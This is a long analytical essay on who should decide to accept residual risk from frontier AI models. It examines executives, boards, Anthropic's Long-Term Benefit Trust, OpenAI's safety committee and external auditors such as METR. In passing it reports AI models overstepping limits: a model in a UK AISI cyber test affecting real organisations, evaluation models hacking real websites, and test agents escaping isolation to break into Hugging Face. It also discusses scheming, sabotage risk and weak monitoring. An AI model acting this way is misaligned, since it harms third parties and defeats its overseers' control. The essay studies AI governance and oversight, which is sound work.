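Whoever chooses the baseline for a risk comparison also has much of the power to accept the risk. Many developers assess how much risk a model adds to what already exists, including the risk from their own earlier models or from competitors' models. If each of ten successive releases adds 10% to the existing risk, every step may look small, but the risk ends up 2.6 times as high.

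Aviation offers a partial model. The FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, even though manufacturers' employees make many of the findings about particular aircraft. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to involve the public more directly, for instance through panels representing different groups. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 0% for consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators on how much risk is acceptable.

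## Should the developer's executives decide for frontier AI?

Even if a government sets the limit on risk, somebody must decide on incomplete evidence whether a particular AI model is within it. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and one other officer make that decision. They have better access to the evidence than any outsider and can hold a model back. But their company profits from releasing it, and most of the people they put at risk had no part in choosing them.

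### The process that researchers proposed

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage process. Before a major decision, such as whether to release a model, the developer writes a safety case. Somebody else, typically an independent third party such as an auditor, reviews it. A decision-maker then uses the case and the review to decide whether to go ahead.

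The developer has to use the safety case to overcome a presumption that the model is unsafe. In the researchers' illustration, the developer must show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance each year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. It must also state how confident it is in each claim. The safety case allows for only about a year of expected improvement in the prompts and tools that people use with the model. Once the improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

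A developer that follows its own safety framework (its published policy on which risks it tests for, what safeguards it requires and who decides) must also explain why following the framework makes the model safe enough. Otherwise, it could write a lenient framework, follow it, and call the model safe.

Buhl and colleagues give a board of directors and a regulator as examples of decision-makers. They do not list executives, although the process would work the same way if an executive made the decision.

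### Who decides now

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Every three to six months, the company's specialists assess the risks from its models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues criticise the draft, and outside experts usually comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that follow from it.

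The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the directors, hear about the decision afterwards. The report needs approval from both only if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision, meaning that Anthropic defends going ahead partly because other companies' models already create similar dangers. Presumably the two officers also judge whether marginal risk plays that role.

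This arrangement combines acts that the British Ministry of Defence's chain of signatures kept apart.

| Act | Who does it under Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| Judging the evidence | Specialists draft and colleagues comment; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate |
| Owning the risk | The same two officers |
| Permitting the activity | Nobody else, unless marginal risk plays a major role, in which case the board and the Trust must approve |
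| Setting the standard | The same two officers propose changes to the policy; the board approves them after consulting the Trust |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest thing to an internal check. But the officer also interprets the policy, and lacks the separate reporting line that protects NASA's technical authorities from programme managers. The policy has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive.

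Under the American defence standard, unfinished checks on critical software send the decision to someone more senior. At Anthropic, an argument about competitors can do that, but missing evidence alone is not a reason to stop or even to ask the board.

Anthropic has sometimes responded to weak evidence by producing additional evidence. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

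*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated the published frameworks of twelve companies in 2025 and found it generally unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta earned no credit.

The raters also looked for a firm rule to halt development when safeguards were inadequate, and no company scored above 50%. In the table below, the Anthropic row describes the July 2026 policy, and the other three rows describe the frameworks that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated.

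| Developer | Executive risk officer | What happens if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides with the chief executive | For its most capable models, Anthropic will delay if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if they all have strong safeguards that it has yet to match; otherwise it may pause but does not promise to |
| OpenAI | None credited | OpenAI will "halt further development" at the critical level of capability, but makes no commitment about withdrawing a model already in use |
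| Google DeepMind | None credited | A score of 25% or less for its commitment to halt; no explicit criteria for accepting risks from misaligned models |
| Meta | None credited | Meta will stop development if safeguards fail, but only if its model would "uniquely enable" the threat |

Many of the frameworks qualify important steps with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", so an executive who wanted to go ahead would seldom have to break a rule. Some of this vagueness is sensible, since nobody knows exactly what the next model will be able to do. The ratings measure what companies have written down, and a company with vague rules might still decide carefully, but outsiders would have no way of telling.

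### Anthropic's August 2026 decision

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. Its longest argument concerns misalignment. Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the constitution that Anthropic has written for its models. The output itself may look harmless. Laid out as numbered claims, the argument looks a good deal like a safety case:

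- The models probably have little ability to do harm covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- Safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm.

Anthropic lists reasons it could be wrong, including that its models may have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts several of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert abilities were false. In the York group's terms, a gap in the evidence for that claim has a high impact.

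A more specific gap concerned a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

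AISI published its account on 4 August. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the incident when the Risk Report came out ten days later, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic therefore judged how likely its models were to misbehave without having examined a detailed record of one doing so.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, but did not slow development broadly. According to thezvi's summary of the reasoning, the claims by themselves supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic thus carried on because it still considered the risk low after allowing for its uncertainty.

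Under the policy, approving that judgement fell to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The Trust could have requested an external review but had not done so. (Anthropic did engage outside reviewers, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the report alone.)

This was a documented acceptance of an overall risk. For the unread transcripts, it did not meet ACARP, the York group's test, which weighs the cost of closing a gap against the gap's impact. Raising the rating partly judged the impact. But greater uncertainty, which is a reason to raise the rating, does not justify leaving the transcripts unread, and Anthropic's policy does not require the company to compare cost and impact for each gap. The York group would also accept a gap more readily if serious counter-evidence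 were unlikely to exist, but AISI had already announced some.

Some invented figures show how demanding the test would be. Suppose a specialist takes a day to study each transcript and charges £1,000 a day, so all 43 cost £43,000, and suppose a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company may leave the transcripts unread only if reading them has less than about a one in 230 million chance of preventing the catastrophe, a claim that would be very hard to defend.

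The answer is less obvious if the company has to pause development for two weeks while its staff read. If the pause costs £500 million, the limit rises to one in 20,000. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in 20,000 from one in 2,000 in a case like this, so the decision would depend on the judgement of the people who would pay for the pause.

The delay may have had a good practical reason, since the transcripts came from AISI's test and ten days is a short time to obtain and analyse them. Anthropic published its examination on 23 October, ten weeks after the Risk Report, so the gap was closer to an open issue that a nuclear licensee returns to later than to one it has decided never to close. But a nuclear licensee would normally need to justify going ahead in the meantime and have a plan for resolving the issue. Anthropic could meet the same standard by giving each serious gap a named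 owner, a reason for leaving it open and a date for closing it.

### What executives know and control

The best argument for leaving the decision to executives is that they can change how a model is built, as well as approve or refuse its release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not merely because test aircraft did not crash. The equivalent decisions for an AI model include what data to train it on, and whether to use a design that performs better but hides more of its reasoning. By the time an outsider sees a finished model, the developer has made those choices, and reversing them may mean training the model again.

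Some of the danger also arises without any release. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use of its models than from use inside the company, where a misaligned model might tamper with safety research or with the training of its successors. By August, Anthropic had a stronger model, Model 2, that it intended only for internal use. Executives clearly pass the control test, whereas someone whose authority began at release would have had no say over Model 2.

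Precedent also supports letting the developer's executives decide, since British nuclear operators, companies that change the railway and the accountable executives of American airlines all own the risks of what they run. Feakins and colleagues apply the same principle to AI. They write that once a developer has documented everything it did about a risk, the "risk owner" or duty holder decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. The developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk.

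This supports executives less than it first appears to, because Feakins and colleagues also write in the same paper that regulators, users and developers all need to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate. An executive could then own the risk, but only within a limit that others had helped set. The precedents support the same conclusion. A British nuclear company owns its risk but still needs the regulator's permission for its more hazardous plans.

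ALARP, the older test for leaving a risk in place, also gives an executive less help with the worst AI risks. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem, but it is hard to see how. No finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so an executive who applied the test literally could never stop spending. In practice, the executive would have to put a finite value on the survival of humanity, and running a software company does not prepare anyone to make that judgement.

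Executives know more than outsiders, but less than one might expect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on conversations with contractors. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it rated the risk in February, so it had to correct that rating in August. thezvi adds that models in one of the company's own evaluations had unintended access to the internet and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted a wide review of past tests.

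These were failures to find a gap, so nobody had the chance to accept it. An outside decision-maker relying on Anthropic's account in February would have known no more. But the cases weaken the claim that executives should decide because they know the system. Their knowledge depends on what their staff have checked and passed on. The chief engineer of the 737 MAX did not hear about the slow test pilot for years. Anthropic reduces the danger somewhat by giving at least 200 employees the full text of each Risk Report, so that someone who knows a safeguard is off could spot the error.

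### Competition and consent

Executives fail the independence test almost by definition. They answer for the company's revenue, often own shares in it, and may have promised a launch date to customers or investors. A British nuclear operator has similar interests, but it rarely risks losing customers to a rival next month if it waits for one more inspection.

Anthropic has openly acknowledged this pressure. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would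 lose the ability to do useful safety research.

That argument is sometimes right. Suppose that a company's model carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe, that a rival's carries 2% for the same amount of use, and that the risk is proportional to use. If the company withdraws its model and all its customers move to the rival, the risk from those customers doubles. If fewer than half of them move, the risk falls. (These figures are invented, and they ignore any effect on the speed of later development.)

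The case for going ahead depends on how dangerous the rival's model is and how many customers would switch to it. The executives have poor evidence about the first and a commercial reason to overestimate both. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply. Two developers can also each believe that the other is more dangerous, and then neither pauses.

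Executives sometimes withhold a model, as Anthropic did when it kept Model 2 internal, but that decision is weak evidence that safety can outweigh profit. Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned by selling access, but thezvi suggests several possible reasons, including that the model was too specialised for general customers or that releasing it would help competitors.

The developer's executives only partly meet the accountability test. Anthropic's policy identifies the two posts that decide, and critics can hold the people in those posts to what the published reports say. The FAA could not offer as much when the House committee asked who had let the 737 MAX keep flying. The consequences executives would face for a bad decision are much less clear. The board can presumably dismiss a chief executive, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of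 the developer's own framework, but both penalties are small compared with a catastrophe. A company can also avoid violating its framework by changing it first. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. It described many of the changes as clarifications, and some gave the Trust more power, but the officers who proposed the changes were themselves bound by the policy.

Executives have no mandate from the public. Customers can read the terms of service and decide not to use a model, but that doesn't protect them from a pathogen that somebody else designed with it. Developers have made little effort to consult the public. Almost all of the twelve companies in the 2025 rating scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept.

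Anthropic's policy gives two of its officers the final decision, but the company does not claim that the decision should be made this way in the long run. In the same policy, it recommends that third parties oversee all the relevant developers and determine which safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic says this could be done through national regulation, and suggests that in the shorter term independent bodies such as auditors might review the arguments under voluntary arrangements.

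## Should the developer's board decide?

At Anthropic, the board of directors usually learns about a release decision after two officers have made it. OpenAI gives directors more power, because a committee of its nonprofit's board can stop a release. Any board has authority over the executives who want to launch a model. But directors depend on those executives for most of what they know, and they owe their legal duties mainly to the company, not to the people its models might harm.

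### What a board can do that executives cannot

A board can replace the chief executive and set the company's risk appetite, which is how much risk the company is willing to take. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a named person should own each risk, that the board should oversee senior managers' decisions about it, and that an independent audit team should be able to challenge those managers. Until regulators set a limit on risk, a developer would set its own, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

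The board's risk limit and the model's abilities together determine how effective the safeguards must be. In a hypothetical case, a board allows a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and the company's specialists estimate the chance without safeguards at one in 20. The safeguards must then prevent 98% of catastrophes, since 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. If the true chance without safeguards is one in five, the same safeguards leave a risk four times the board's limit. The directors would still believe that the company was within their limit, because their managers had given them the one in 20 estimate.

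Directors can partly protect themselves by questioning reviewers without a manager present. The senior NASA officials who approved Challenger's last launch never heard the engineers' objection, and a private conversation might have changed that.

Board oversight only works if staff are willing to talk. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a week after the company dismissed them from its safety staff. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. The three said the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but if they are right, the committee is losing a source of information that management does not control.

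### What OpenAI's safety committee can stop

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation, which is a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The company builds and sells the models. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on certain terms. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

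- The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
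- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

The committee can halt a model even if it meets the thresholds, a power Britain's rail regulator lacks. This power is well suited to assurance deficits because a model can pass every test on the list while an important question remains untested, and the committee can refuse it for that reason alone.

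The attorneys general do not approve models themselves. OpenAI must notify California in advance of any material change to the committee's authority. Under the Delaware terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the company's board within a year. Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that her office would monitor OpenAI every quarter and sue if necessary.

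The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. The testimony appears in a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring. This is the kind of evidence Rosenbacke and colleagues want as proof that somebody can stop a system. But the public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays, so it is hard to tell whether it found serious gaps or minor ones.

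The committee's part in OpenAI's worst known incident is even less clear. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later.

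Continuing the tests meant accepting a large assurance deficit, because nobody yet understood what the agents were doing. Employees seem to have decided to continue, and there is no public sign that the committee knew about it. A power to halt releases would not have helped, since the harm came from a test. The committee's wider right of approval might cover such tests, but OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security".

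The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. The campaign also found that OpenAI had not updated its main safety framework since April 2025, despite planning to review it every year. The framework still lacked safeguards for models with "critical" abilities when OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached that level in cyber operations. OpenAI was therefore choosing the safeguards after it knew which model needed them. A board that takes charge of the standard has to insist that the framework is kept current and the safeguards are defined before a model is ready to launch.

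OpenAI has since strengthened the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026), a longtime AI safety researcher, announced on 9 September that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. If he stays off the company's board, he would also be the second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board.

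### Anthropic's board and its Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust exists so that people with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October, Kahn (2026) reported the appointment of the latest trustee, Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

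The right to choose a majority of directors does not guarantee a majority in a vote. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats in early October. The chief executive, the president and a director elected by investors held three, and the Trust had filled only three of its four. The chief executive could break a tie. If the three Trust directors had wanted to stop a release and the other three had disagreed, the release would have gone ahead.

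Anthropic sold shares to the public in November (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust still elects most of the directors, but a single share belonging to the co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the chief executive, whom the Trust is supposed to help check, is part of the group that can overrule it. The agreement that governs the Trust was not public as of early October.

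The board and the Trust seldom have to approve a Risk Report, but Anthropic's safety policy gives both bodies ways to learn about problems. Since April 2026, the Trust has had a right to regular briefings, and it can order an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewer. The board hears every quarter about alleged breaches of the policy. An employee's complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must reach at least one director.

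Anthropic gives outside reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. Directors who have to approve a report could therefore vote before they hear from the reviewers. Anthropic hopes the reviews will be finished first in future.

None of this limits the board's authority. Delaware law puts a company's business under its board's direction, so Anthropic's directors could order the chief executive to hold back a model, though they would first need to know of a reason to do so.

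### When the developer belongs to a larger group

Google DeepMind is part of Google, so the nearest board with outside directors is that of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, two of the company's own councils or a compliance council at Google could approve the response to a dangerous capability. All three councils are internal, and the framework gave Alphabet's directors no specific role. DeepMind had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021.

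Alphabet's directors could still intervene, as Anthropic's could. But they also oversee search, advertising, phones and self-driving cars, and they would probably hear about a gap in the evidence about one model only if a manager thought it mattered to the whole group.

### The 2023 dismissal at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

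Helen Toner, one of those three, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the three, testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo criticising Altman at other directors' request. Much of his material came from a single executive, and he had not checked all of it with the people involved. He thought the board had rushed the dismissal because it was inexperienced.

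The directors therefore had trouble finding out what was happening in their own company, and then acted on evidence that they had barely tested. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal, and that concerns about product safety had not. The episode is poor evidence about how a board would handle a dangerous model. It is better evidence that a board may be unable to use its greatest power when staff and investors oppose it. (Many employees also had money at stake, because a sale of their shares was pending.)

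A missing test would rarely justify dismissing a chief executive. To deal with such a gap, a board needs smaller powers, such as the power to request a delay until there is more data. These requests are much less demanding for everyone, which may be why Kolter's committee met no resistance.

### What the law requires of directors

Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty for directors to oversee safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court considered a shareholder's suit over a listeria outbreak that killed three people and was caused by ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular way of hearing about it, although managers had received reports of contamination. The court let the suit proceed, holding that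 directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring a risk so central to the business, and that complying with food regulations did not show that Blue Bell's directors had done so.

Two years later, Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors after the 737 MAX crashes. It found that shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety, no committee responsible for it, and no requirement that management report on it regularly. The directors settled for $237.5 million before trial, and Boeing agreed to add a director with relevant safety expertise.

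These cases give directors a strong reason to ask for regular safety reports. A director who ignores a serious warning in those reports may also be liable, so directors would be sensible to ask managers to list the gaps they have decided to leave open. But directors only have to make an honest effort to monitor the danger, so a board that did this and then accepted far too much uncertainty would probably be safe from this kind of suit.

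Directors owe this duty to the company. Shareholders sued on Boeing's behalf, so the settlement went to Boeing, and the directors' insurers paid it. The victims' families had to bring their own claims.

### Public benefit status and safety officers

One reply is that a public benefit corporation has already solved this problem, because its directors may put the public first. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the form allows directors to serve shareholders, people affected by the company's conduct, and its public mission. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Musk's high offer for shareholders' sake, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation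 could have weighed other considerations.

With this freedom, a director who wants to delay a profitable model has a legal defence. A director who wants to release it usually has one too, because the law requires directors to balance competing interests but lets them decide how. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that balance, so the status gives the public no way to demand caution.

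OpenAI's terms are stronger, because they rule out considering profit in safety decisions and two elected attorneys general can act if OpenAI breaks them. That gives its committee a weak mandate from the voters of California and Delaware, which Anthropic's Trust lacks. The independence of OpenAI's directors is more doubtful. When Not For Private Gain examined the company's board, all of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on it, and the two newest ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers.

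Another proposal is a safety officer who answers to the board. The directors would appoint the officer and set the officer's pay, and only they could dismiss the officer. NASA's technical authorities similarly report outside the programmes they check. Such an officer could tell the board that a manager's estimate of one in 20 was a guess. Few developers have anything similar. Seven of the twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 0% for involving internal auditors, who could do part of the job.

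This would improve the directors' knowledge more than any change to their legal duties, and make it practical to send them the hardest cases. Anthropic already requires the board and the Trust to approve decisions that rely on competitors' behaviour, and it could extend this requirement to decisions that rely on evidence nobody has collected. The directors would then have to either knowingly accept a serious gap or refuse it.

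## Should external auditors decide?

Directors learn most of what they know about a model from the managers who built it. An external auditor could check the managers' account without owing a duty to the company's shareholders. But "auditing" can mean testing a model, giving an opinion on the developer's safety case, or issuing a certificate the developer needs before releasing the model. Only the power to certify includes the authority to accept a residual assurance deficit, and no auditor appears to hold that power over a frontier model today.

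### Tests and opinions

METR, a nonprofit, tests frontier AI models and comments on what developers write about them. In June 2026, before Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities quickly. Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to establish a limit, and it solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. It did not have enough hard tasks to settle the question by testing, so it relied partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

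A month earlier, METR (2026) had published an opinion on the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in the report alone. It agreed only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, so the opinion had some effect, but customers had already been using the model for about three months.

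European rules on outside evaluators mainly concern tests. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own testing. A developer may skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. A developer may also skip them if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

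The code therefore treats a missing outside evaluation much like an assurance deficit, and lets the developer decide whether to proceed despite it. The developer must send any available reports by outside evaluators to the EU's AI Office, but the evaluators cannot stop a release.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine whole companies. An auditor would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would also cover models the company uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions.

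They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how far an audit's conclusion still depends on trusting the company.

| Level | What the auditor does | Access | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Checks claims about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Some non-public information | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
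| AAL-2 | Assesses risks across the company and relies less on its statements | More non-public information than at AAL-1 | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and verifies more claims directly | Deeper than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rules out significant deception by the company | Deep enough to expose deliberate concealment | Not yet feasible |

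Depending on the level, auditors might need to see a model's internal workings and training process, how the company divides its computing power, and its records of safety decisions. They might also interview staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Even AAL-1 was rare when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025. Most evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read the answers, as any customer can. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits to reach AAL-1. For that review, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other material.

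Brundage and colleagues compared AI evaluations with audits in other industries. Financial auditors read a client's confidential records, test its internal controls and follow standard rules on conflicts of interest. Food and consumer products are checked at several stages. AI evaluators mostly worked under confidential contracts that differed between companies, and the developer could influence what they examined, when, and how much they published. They usually tested a model once, and companies often updated it afterwards without letting them test it again. Few examined how a company managed risk, which is where the Nimrod and 737 MAX investigators found many of the worst failures.

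One of their proposals would be particularly useful for residual assurance deficits. Every audit finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. If an auditor found a model safe because it could not write working malware, that finding would lapse once an update gave the model this ability. Somebody would then have to make a fresh decision, as an incoming British duty holder does.

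### METR's October 2026 review

METR's review of the misalignment argument in Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how limited an external opinion can be. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, though METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

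The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

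These two judgements are compatible, because a reviewer can have other reasons to think a conclusion is probably true while also thinking it was poorly checked. In the York group's terms, METR thought the safety argument's conclusion was probably true but found large gaps in the confidence argument.

The reason for the best guess also matters. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, the conclusion gets weaker with each more capable model, even if the safeguards stay just as good.

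Anthropic's internal report contained examples, withheld from the public version, that led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, and could not have discovered this without METR.

METR had described a residual assurance deficit more clearly than most reviewers in other industries, but it had no power to accept or refuse it. Anthropic's two officers had already made that decision. The review appeared on 20 October, more than three months after the end of the period the Risk Report covered. If METR had concluded that the risk was high, Anthropic could have carried on as before. A British rail proposer can also overrule its assessor, but it at least has to document the disagreement.

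### Better access, with redactions

The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require them to remove sensitive findings.

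That remaining right became important within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR saw a great deal of confidential evidence for the assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

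Anthropic's reason may well be good, since publishing a faster way to build AI could be dangerous. But readers then have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR found ambiguous.

Cotra had argued against this kind of dependence in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. Outsiders could then also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

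METR and Anthropic also disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. METR can tell the public that the models may have crossed it, but Anthropic decides whether they have.

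### Licensing private verifiers

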